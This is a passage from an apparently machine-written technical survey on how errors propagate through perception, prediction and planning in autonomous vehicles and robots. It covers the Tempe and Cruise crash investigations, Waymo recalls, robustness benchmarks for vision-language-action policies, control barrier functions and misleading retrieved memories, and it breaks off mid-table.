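Researchers seldom measure stage gains directly. *ReCAPA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close with a planning system for long tasks in simulated homes and in the video game Minecraft. The system makes corrections at three levels, comparing each action with the current subgoal, each subgoal with the progress so far, and the whole sequence of actions with the original instruction.

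The ReCAPA paper tests whether its method limits the spread of errors by measuring an error propagation rate. For a lag of k steps, this is the probability of an error k steps after an earlier error, minus the probability of an error k steps after a correct step. A rate of zero means that an error is equally likely in both cases. On OmniGibson, a set of simulated household tasks, the rate at ten steps was 0.082 for ReCAPA, about 0.3 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5, and above 0.45 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The three comparison models date from 2024 and 2025.

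These figures describe how errors spread over later time steps, not from one stage to the next. They also don't prove that one error caused another, since a cluttered kitchen could produce errors at step 5 and step 15 independently. ReCAPA's rate was roughly a quarter of GPT-4o mini's, but it scored only about four points higher on the household tasks (50.6 against 46.7). Either most of the failures had other causes, or many of the errors the metric counts do no lasting harm.

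Switching off ReCAPA's corrections lowered its score from 50.6 to 42.7, which is evidence that they help. The most useful levels varied by task. With only two of the three levels active, the household score was higher when one of them was the comparison with the original instruction. In Minecraft, the best pair was actions and subgoals.

Crash investigations have no control group, but they can follow a single error through named stages at intervals of a fraction of a second.

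### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's records. This timeline condenses a longer one in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

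| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | continues |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | continues |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | continues |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | continues |
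| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | continues |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the vehicle's lane | steering plan no longer works; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the vehicle's lane | sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |

#### From label to prediction

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it assumed a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the positions it had recorded under the old label.

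This explains the pattern in the table. Each new label usually reset the prediction to "stationary". If the label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would move along the next lane, as a car or cyclist normally would there. No prediction had her walking across the road. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and its design did not account for jaywalkers.

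The sensors had detected the woman in good time, and a straight line through her successive positions would probably have led into the vehicle's lane. But the label assigned to her was wrong, and that label determined whether the software used the position data at all.

#### From prediction to braking

Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking increased. By a rough calculation, stopping from 45 mph within these limits takes about 42 metres. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was 74 metres away. With a correct prediction, the software could have begun an ordinary automatic stop as late as a little over two seconds before impact and stopped in time.

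At 1.5 seconds, the software finally placed her partly in the vehicle's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. Because it still treated her as stationary, the plan didn't account for her walking, and 0.3 seconds later it no longer worked.

A collision that the software could prevent only by exceeding its braking limits counted as an emergency. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and computed another path, or until the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software still didn't apply maximum braking, because it was designed to do so only for collisions it could prevent completely.

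The suppression probably made the impact much worse. Tempe police estimated that the vehicle could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It had about 22 metres left when the suppression began. Immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have removed most of the speed. Instead, the vehicle was travelling at 39 mph when the operator began to steer, 0.02 seconds before impact.

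#### The people and the company

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and kept looking down for the next five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

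It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

Uber relied on the operator as the stage that would stop any error the software let through. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

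After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes. A wrong label can still lead to a wrong goal, but the error no longer erases the evidence of movement. The software also now brakes as hard as permitted to soften a collision it can't prevent, and Volvo's systems stay available.

Tempe is a clear case of an error passing from classification to prediction and then to planning, but it is poor evidence that errors grow through feedback. The vehicle held a nearly constant speed for most of the sequence, and nothing in the record suggests that its own actions led to the wrong labels. The danger grew because the vehicle kept getting closer. The prediction error itself didn't build up, since each change of label reset the prediction to the same default.

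### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) gave the state utilities regulator a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines the two documents into a single timeline and adds a safety analysis.

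#### From a lost track to a pull-over

A human-driven Nissan hit a woman at about 22 mph and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise's software had been tracking her for more than half a minute, but after the Nissan hit her, it classified and tracked her only intermittently. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before contact, because it detected something in the space ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

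The software then used the object track from the moment before contact to work out which part of the car had been hit. At such close range, the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only one of her legs, which was raised towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact. She had actually been in front of the car, and the left front wheel had run over her.

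After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop. For this supposed side impact, the software instead directed it to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed where it was, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position. About a twentieth of a second after coming to a halt, the car moved off again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres), at up to 7.7 mph.

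The car stopped because the woman's body resisted its motion and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software registered this as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The dragging required two independent errors, one in the impact location and one in the lane edge. If either estimate had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it first stopped. A simple chain of gains leaves out cases like this, where a later stage does harm only if two of its inputs are wrong at once.

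#### Which error got through

According to Exponent, the intermittent classification did not contribute to what the car did after the collision. Cruise's software responded to every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so a wrong label had no effect at that handover. The position error, however, determined which response the software chose. In Tempe, the positions had been usable but the label was harmful.

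Koopman mainly criticises how the software used its recent history. It had tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, then lost track of her, then hit something it could not identify. In his view, this should have been enough to keep the car stopped until a remote operator had looked at the scene. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was dragging her. Exponent likewise states that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

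Koopman also objects to the idea of a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the stable stopped state that a driverless car should reach after a problem. Despite the name, it doesn't guarantee the lowest risk, and moving the car to reach it caused the dragging.

Koopman and Exponent emphasize different things about the first collision. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. But it also calculated that the car could have avoided all contact by starting to brake when the woman landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman takes this as evidence against the common argument that good sensors and fast reactions make a driverless car safe, since the sensors and computers were fast enough but the tracking had failed.

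Both accounts depend on data from Cruise, which redacted much of the technical analysis before publishing it. Koopman recommends assuming that the documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. The basic chain of events is still credible, because Cruise had little to gain from inventing it.

Feedback played a small role. The car drove over the woman and moved her to a place where its sensors could hardly detect her, so its own action made the next observation worse. This happened once, and the other feedback effect, wheel slip, stopped the car. Neither effect shows an error that grows over repeated cycles.

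### Waymo's closed lanes, 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has had more recent failures on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered work zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, where cars drove past signs closing a ramp. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo decided on the recall in June, and it covered 3,871 vehicles.

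In the filing, Waymo attributes the cars' entries into work zones to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the work zone. Failing to recognise a work zone is a perception error, while recognising it and entering anyway to avoid something else is a planning error. The two could also be connected, for instance if perception passed an uncertain detection of another hazard to the planner as certain. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

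Five of the Phoenix entries occurred on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so the 13 cases probably come from far fewer than 13 separate weaknesses.

The software update addressed both stages. It improved the recognition of work zones and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when the car detects that it *may* be in one, so the planner can respond to uncertainty instead of waiting for a definite label.

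Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its other markets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the November incidents happened despite the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

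Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall.

The other recall, which resembles the discarded history in Tempe, followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car obeyed the officer, but then something temporarily blocked its view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that the car stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and rolled forward into another vehicle. The instruction to stop still applied, but the car seems to have acted as if the instruction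 had ended when the officer disappeared from view.

These public notices do not show how the fault passed from one stage to the next. The closed-lane problem may have returned because the June update failed to fix the original error, or because a different error led to the same result. Without internal records like those from Tempe and San Francisco, we can't tell which. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how errors propagate and contain no evidence that they grow through feedback.

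Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. According to The Straits Times, the company also says that its cars do better than comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injuries. Closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of all driving, so the cars could have a good overall record and still have a serious weakness in rare situations. But if Waymo's claim is right, most perception and planning errors in these cars probably either stay small or are stopped by a later stage.

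### Safe components and safe systems

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash, and Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure in Tempe. Both crashes seem to support the well-known argument in safety engineering that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe.

Each stage is safe only for certain inputs. Let Aᵢ be the set of inputs that stage i can handle safely, and let Gᵢ be the set of outputs it can produce from them. The chain is safe if Gᵢ lies inside Aᵢ₊₁ at every handover. In a closed loop, the resulting motion must also lead to sensor readings that the first stage can handle safely. Testing each stage separately does not check any of these conditions.

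Suppose the inspection robot's perception software is accurate to within 10 centimetres, and its planner can tolerate position errors of up to 15 centimetres. The two are safe together. If the planner can tolerate only 5 centimetres, the robot can hit a wall even if each program passes its own tests, because the perception software's errors can be larger than the planner can handle.

Cruise's pull-over routine was a reasonable response to a minor side impact, and it did what its designers intended. But it was not safe for all the inputs that the collision software could give it.

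However, the crashes are not clear examples of safe components combining badly. "No fault" here means that the software ran as written, but the collision software still gave the wrong answer, so a critic could fairly call it unsafe. Cruise's map contained an error, and Uber's designers had left out pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. Koopman uses "functional insufficiency" for cases like these, in which a part works as built but its design isn't good enough for the situation. On that reading, the crashes show only that a component's specification can be inadequate.

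The argument shows that safe components can make an unsafe system, but not how often they do. If Waymo's overall record is as good as the company says, engineers can make the combination work most of the time. Component tests are still useful. If engineers can prove that every output of one stage is an acceptable input for the next, the separate guarantees add up to a guarantee for the chain. But nobody can list every situation a learned perception system may meet, and few people would have thought to include a pedestrian thrown from the next lane.

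A system can also be safer than its parts, because an independent check can stop an error without identifying what went wrong. Cruise's wheel-slip monitor, for example, could not detect pedestrians, but it stopped the car from dragging one any further.

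## Loss of invariance: irrelevant changes and safe sets

Tests of a stage cover only certain inputs, and a burnt-out lamp or a bumped camera can produce inputs outside that range. Engineers describe the resulting failures as a loss of invariance. The word has two technical meanings:

- **Output invariance** is a property of a stage. If f is the stage and x its input, then f(T(x)) = f(x) for every change T that is irrelevant to the task. For example, the inspection robot's estimate of its distance from the gauge should be the same whether the wall is white or grey.
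- **Set invariance** is a property of the whole moving system. If the robot starts in a given set of states, here the safe set, it never leaves that set.

A robot's outputs can be invariant to irrelevant changes without the robot staying in its safe set, and the reverse is also possible. Its distance estimate may be unaffected by the colour of a wall while its controller still drives it into the wall. A controller can also keep the robot safe with an estimate that varies with the light, provided the variation stays within the safety margin. Uber's software in Tempe lacked output invariance because it discarded the pedestrian's tracking history when it gave her a new label, even though her past positions hadn't changed.

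### Outputs that ought to change

Invariance is sometimes the wrong requirement. If someone turns a box by 30 degrees, the gripper has to turn by 30 degrees too. Mathematicians call this equivariance, and in the simplest case it means f(T(x)) = T(f(x)). A policy that grasped every box at the same angle would be invariant to rotation, but it would often miss.

Whether a stage's output should stay the same after a change also depends on how the stage expresses that output. Suppose a policy outputs hand positions measured from the robot's base. If a cleaner knocks the camera sideways, the whole image changes but the correct positions don't. If the policy instead outputs movements from the hand's current position, a different starting pose calls for different movements, even with the same mug in the same place. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports that expressing actions in a local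 frame, chosen from the current observation, helped most when the camera or the starting pose changed.

A policy should still succeed at the task under all of these changes, so most experiments measure success instead of comparing actions. A policy can fail these tests by changing its action when it shouldn't or by not changing it when it should. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports both problems in the same high-scoring models.

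### Changing one condition at a time

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Its standard version has four suites of ten tasks, and many VLAs complete more than 95% of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out one way the test is easy. It repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds, and changes only the objects' starting positions, very slightly.

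*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the same tasks while changing one kind of condition at a time. The table gives the average loss across the ten models, calculated from the paper's results, and the success rates of two well-known models. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of an open-source VLA, and π0 is a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

| Change | Average loss (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
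|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

On average, changes to geometry lowered performance far more than changes to appearance did, but the effects varied widely between models. Lighting changes lowered the score of one version of OpenVLA-OFT by 6 points and that of the original OpenVLA by 72.

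A second camera on the robot's wrist explains part of the difference. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The tests moved only the external camera, so the wrist camera still provided a usable close-up view of the hand and object.

Fei and colleagues doubled the camera's distance from the scene in some tests and swung it far around the table in others, so their description of the changes as modest is debatable. A camera bolted to a factory wall would rarely move that much, so the 62-point loss is probably larger than an ordinary bump would cause.

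Zhou and colleagues moved the target object by increasing amounts. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, while the newer π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. The arms tended to reach for where the object had stood in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

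### What a high score had hidden

A model can score well on LIBERO without understanding any language. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* with a small network of about 90 million parameters that had no robotics pretraining and could not read text. It received an index identifying the task instead of a written instruction. It scored between 98.8% and 100% on three suites, within a point of the best published results, and 92.4% on the suite of long tasks.

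This shows that the score can't distinguish a model with general skill from one without it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove other high-scoring models lack that skill.

They also object to how people interpret LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. The altered inputs lie outside the training data, so a drop in performance may reflect weak generalisation instead of overfitting to the benchmark. This distinction matters for comparing research methods, but less for safety, because a robot in a real building will meet unfamiliar inputs.

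Jiang and colleagues' own test avoids this problem because it moves objects only within the range used in training. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, coloured blocks can start anywhere within a range during training, but the official test fixes their positions. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range instead, one model's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14.

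### Policies that ignore the instruction

Rewording may cause only a small loss in LIBERO-Plus because the model ignores much of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four suites. They then asked for a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object.

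Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this across all four suites in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1% of the tasks, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. The scene is often enough to identify the task, except in the suite where every task uses the same scene. In that suite, none of the three models did better than about 10%.

They also gave the robots new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. In one suite, removing the old task's object raised the models' average success at the new task from 20% to 40%, which is good evidence that the familiar object was drawing the arm towards it.

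Other tests gave similar results. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions had a 44.6% success rate across 24 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. *InstructMove* (2026) found that a valid description could direct π0.5 to a new object, but that the arm often grasped something even when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there.

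Some policies use the instruction only as a label for a stored movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes these from policies that follow the scene alone. Using instructions as labels may explain why Kim, Kim and colleagues found in *LIBERO-Para* that VLAs failed on paraphrases, since a reworded instruction may no longer match the label.

These failures matter for safety because people usually correct a robot by giving it instructions. A policy that fetches the familiar object regardless of its instruction may also ignore a warning to leave a particular object alone, although none of the experiments tested a command to stop.

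Fang and colleagues' remedy is to compute one action with the instruction, a₁, and one without it, a₀, and then exaggerate the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Setting ω above one gives the instruction more weight. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied a₀, π0.5's success rate on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, but it still performed the old task in 36.2% of trials.

### The tests of autumn 2026

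Newer benchmarks also disturb the robot during a task. *LIBERO-VPro* (September 2026) covers about 196,000 simulated runs by three VLAs and three world-action models, which also learn to predict what will happen next.

Hiding the target object from the cameras left success rates between 81% and 93%, but moving the target and putting another object in its usual place reduced them to between 4% and 22%. These results suggest that the policies coped with a hidden target because they had memorised where it would be. In trials with a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten runs of each of two tasks under normal conditions. With another object in the target's usual place, it succeeded once in ten runs of one task and never in the other.

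*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tests 17 policies on eight tasks. It makes 22 kinds of change before a run and 20 during one. Changes made before a run lowered the policies' average success by 25 to 42 points, and changes made during a run lowered it by 17 to 33.

Combining changes could reduce success much more than either change alone. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of runs under one change and 94.2% under another. If the two had acted independently, about 66% of runs with both would have succeeded, but only 12.5% did. The other four policies in this experiment succeeded in 9% to 13% of runs. These rates are close to one in eight, so the combination may have made seven of the eight tasks nearly impossible for any current policy.

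The most recent test, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), ran seven VLAs on all 40 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. On average, the models kept only 33% of their normal success when something blocked part of the camera image, and 39% when the reported position of the robot's hand contained random errors. Both reduced success more than moving the camera, which these tests shifted by no more than 5 centimetres and 15 degrees.

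Almost all of these experiments measure task failure, and most failed tasks hurt nobody. *VLA-Arena* is an exception. It includes a separate group of safety tasks and reports that leading VLAs neglect safety constraints. Success rates also don't show whether an error grew during the run, but a displaced camera can cause a steady error in one direction, which is the kind that accumulates fastest.

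### Can training restore invariance?

Training on varied data helps with the variations it contains. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from altered scenes. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

The improvement did not carry over to a different set of changes. LIBERO-Pro2.0 includes a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on the LIBERO-Plus data. That version averaged 59.2% under changes made before the run, while the one trained only on the original four suites averaged 59.3%.

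Other methods handle some changes well but do much worse under camera changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success on LIBERO-Plus from new starting poses but 60.9% under camera changes. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two points each to lighting, background and image noise, and nothing to rewording, but its success fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

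Output invariance requires the output to stay the same under *every* irrelevant change, and no list of tests can establish that. Set invariance is a more practical goal because it allows outputs to vary as long as the robot stays safe.

### Nagumo's condition

In 1942, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when a moving system stays inside a set. At every point on the set's boundary, the system's velocity must point inwards or along the boundary. For a smooth system whose present state determines its future, this condition is necessary and sufficient. Motion in the interior doesn't matter, because the system can't leave without crossing the boundary.

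Suppose the inspection robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Nagumo's condition requires that the robot not be moving towards the wall when it is exactly 0.5 metres away. At 0.51 metres, it may still approach at full speed. A robot that could stop instantly would be safe under this rule, but a real one needs a speed limit that takes effect earlier.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function supplies such a limit. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

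dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. A system that starts with h = h₀ then has h of at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so h never becomes negative.

In the wall example, h can be the distance d minus 0.5 metres if the robot can change its speed instantly. With α = 1 per second, the inequality limits the speed towards the wall to (d − 0.5) metres per second, with d in metres. At 2.5 metres from the wall the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s, at 1 metre it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 metres it must stop.

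The planner doesn't have to account for the inequality, because a filter between the planner and the motors can check each proposed action against it and replace any that fails with the closest action that passes. The guarantee holds even if the planner is a large neural network that nobody fully understands, provided that h, the model of the robot's motion and the state estimate are correct.

Choosing h is the difficult part, because every state in the safe set must offer at least one action that satisfies the inequality. Distance alone fails this test for a robot with limited brakes. At 10 centimetres from a wall and 2 m/s, its distance is still positive, but no available action can prevent a collision. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

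h = d − v²/(2b)

where v is the speed towards the wall and b the strongest braking available. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Braking is therefore always an acceptable action.

### A robot that has to brake

Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If 0.3 seconds pass between a sensor reading and the start of braking, it travels another 0.6 metres first. If its perception software can also overestimate the distance by up to 0.2 metres, the safe margin is 1.8 metres. If the robot orders full braking when its reading falls to 1.8 metres, it is at least 1.6 metres from the wall, which is just enough to stop.

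Now suppose a lamp fails, and in the dimmer light the software overestimates the distance by 0.5 metres. When it reads 1.8 metres, the robot is really 1.3 metres from the wall. The robot travels 0.6 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 0.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. The controller is unchanged and the mathematics is still correct, but the assumption about perception is false, so a loss of output invariance has caused a loss of set invariance.

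The mistake would not show up in the robot's own records. If the software calculates h from its reading minus the 0.2-metre allowance, the calculated value stays at or above zero until the impact. Feng and colleagues propose measuring a robot's controllability partly by how often it satisfies its barrier function. That measure is informative only if h is calculated from true distances, for example from an independent sensor.

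The allowance for delay can fail in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' tests, all seven VLAs did worse as the delay before each action grew, and at the longest delay they kept 16% to 44% of their normal success rate. The effect depends on the task. In LIBERO-VPro's trials with a real arm, delaying the external camera by one planning cycle cut π0.5's success rate from 100% to 20% on a pick-and-place task but did not lower it on a shorter object-moving task.

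### Allowing for measurement error

In 2020, Sarah Dean, Andrew Taylor and colleagues introduced measurement-robust control barrier functions, which build the perception error into the inequality. The chosen action has to be safe for every true state that is consistent with the measurement. If the estimate x̂ can be wrong by up to ε, it is enough that

dh/dt − ε(k₁ + k₂|u|) ≥ −αh

with h and dh/dt calculated at x̂. Here u is the motor command, and the constants k₁ and k₂ depend on how quickly the terms in the original inequality change with the state. Larger errors and stronger commands both require a wider margin. For the robot that can change speed instantly, the rule amounts to subtracting ε from the measured distance.

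The bound ε can vary with the measurement, so software could assign a larger one to a dark image. In the braking example, a robot that allowed for an error of 0.5 metres would brake at a reading of 2.1 metres instead of 1.8. Alternatively, if the software had the right bound, the robot could prevent the crash with a fairly small reduction in speed, arriving at the 1.8-metre mark at about 1.75 m/s.

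Finding that bound is the main practical problem. Engineers usually estimate it by comparing perception outputs with known positions, so the result applies only to conditions like those they tested. The LIBERO experiments measure task success rather than distance errors, but they suggest that a bound estimated in familiar conditions could fail badly after a camera has moved. Some errors have no useful bound. For example, if the software fails to detect a glass door, it reports the distance to whatever is behind the door.

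A very cautious bound can also leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose it has 0.3 metres of clearance on each side of a corridor and its position estimate may be off by 0.4 metres. It could be touching either wall, so the inequality requires it to move away from both at once, which is impossible. The robot then needs a separate fallback.

### Hazards that have no simple formula

Barrier functions work best when safety depends on measurable quantities such as distance, speed, force or joint angle. But many household hazards depend on what things are and what people may do with them. If a robot puts a pan on a low table near a child, it can calculate the distance between them, but the danger also depends on how hot the pan is, whether the handle sticks out, and whether the child is likely to reach for it.

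An engineer could replace this hazard with a simple rule, such as keeping every pan at least a metre from every person. The h for that rule is easy to define, but the rule would stop the robot from handing a pan to a cook, and it would let the robot leave a hot pan 1.1 metres from a toddler who can walk.

A vision-language model could instead identify which objects are dangerous and pass suitable limits to the filter. Learned safety filters go further and use a trained network to classify which states are safe. The mathematical guarantee then depends on the accuracy of these classifications. If the model labels the hot pan as cold, the filter will enforce the wrong safe set even if the filter itself works correctly.

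The objection therefore limits what barrier functions can guarantee, but a filter that keeps the arm from striking the child is still useful even if it can't recognise a hot pan. Feng and colleagues argue that checks on meaning can't replace checks on physical feasibility, because an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous movement.

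## Spurious context from memory and retrieval

Spurious context is information that looks relevant and influences the agent but is false or irrelevant in the present situation. For example, a note that a robot retrieves from memory may describe another day, another room or an event that never happened. A safety filter that checks only distances and speeds can't detect the mismatch.

### How a robot retrieves a memory

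Qu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatist Robot*, describe a typical design. Their robot has four legs and an arm, with GPT-4o as its planner. It stores and retrieves experiences in four steps:

1. After a completed task, GPT-4o summarises which actions failed and which worked. The software stores the summary under a key, a short text that combines the user's instruction with a description of the first camera image.
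2. A second model converts the key into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When a new task arrives, the software builds a key for it in the same way and ranks the stored keys by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b are the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
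4. The software places the best-ranked summaries in the planner's prompt, beside the instruction and the current image.

The ranking compares descriptions, which can omit facts that determine whether an action is safe, such as the remaining battery charge or a locked door round the corner. A perception error can also misdirect the search. If GPT-4o describes a bowl as a plate, the search key changes and a different memory may rank first.

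A retrieved note could mislead the inspection robot in at least four ways:

- **Irrelevant:** the note explains how to read a different kind of gauge.
- **Correlated with success without causing it:** every successful patrol in memory took place with the lights on, so the planner waits for the lights before it sets off.
- **Outdated:** the note recommends a side corridor that builders have since closed.
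- **Wrongly recorded:** the note lists the gauge as photographed, but the photograph shows a fire alarm.

Better ranking can keep irrelevant notes out of the prompt, but it is much less effective at filtering out outdated or wrongly recorded ones, which may closely match the current situation.

### Irrelevant memories

Qu and colleagues measured how the choice of memories affects planning accuracy. From a store of 100 memories, they gave GPT-4o different selections and checked whether the first action it planned was right on 12 tasks, without having the robot carry it out. Accuracy was 17% with five random memories, 74% with the whole store in the prompt, and 89% with the five best-ranked memories.

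The prompt with the whole store included the useful memories, so the 15-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the irrelevant ones hurt performance. The 17% is harder to interpret because five random memories rarely include a useful one, and the experiment had no setting without memories. We therefore can't tell whether the random ones did harm or simply didn't help.

A furniture experiment suggests that retrieved documents may not help when they match the task poorly. Temiraliev, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act*, had GPT-4o predict which parts connect to each other in 102 pieces of IKEA furniture. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missing and invented connections. The score was 0.446 without a manual and 0.537 with the right one. With manuals for three similar pieces of the same type, it was 0.513. When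 the search could also return other types of furniture, the score fell to 0.441, about the same as with no manual.

#### Safety rules that match the wrong scene

Irrelevant context did more damage in a test of safety rules. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, used simulated household tasks in which the instruction is harmless but hazards come up along the way. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate may find the plate dusty. A run counts as a safe success only if the robot completes the task and deals with every hazard.

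They compared two ways of choosing which rules to show the planner. One ranks rules by how closely their text resembles a description of the whole scene. The other keeps a graph of objects, their states and their relative positions, and shows a rule only when the graph contains the exact pattern in the rule, such as something flammable next to a heat source. Some rules must also match the planner's next intended action. For instance, a fragile glass on a counter is a hazard only if the robot is about to wipe the counter.

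| Rules shown to the planner | Safe success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 69.3% |
| Chosen by text similarity | 24.0% | 62.0% |
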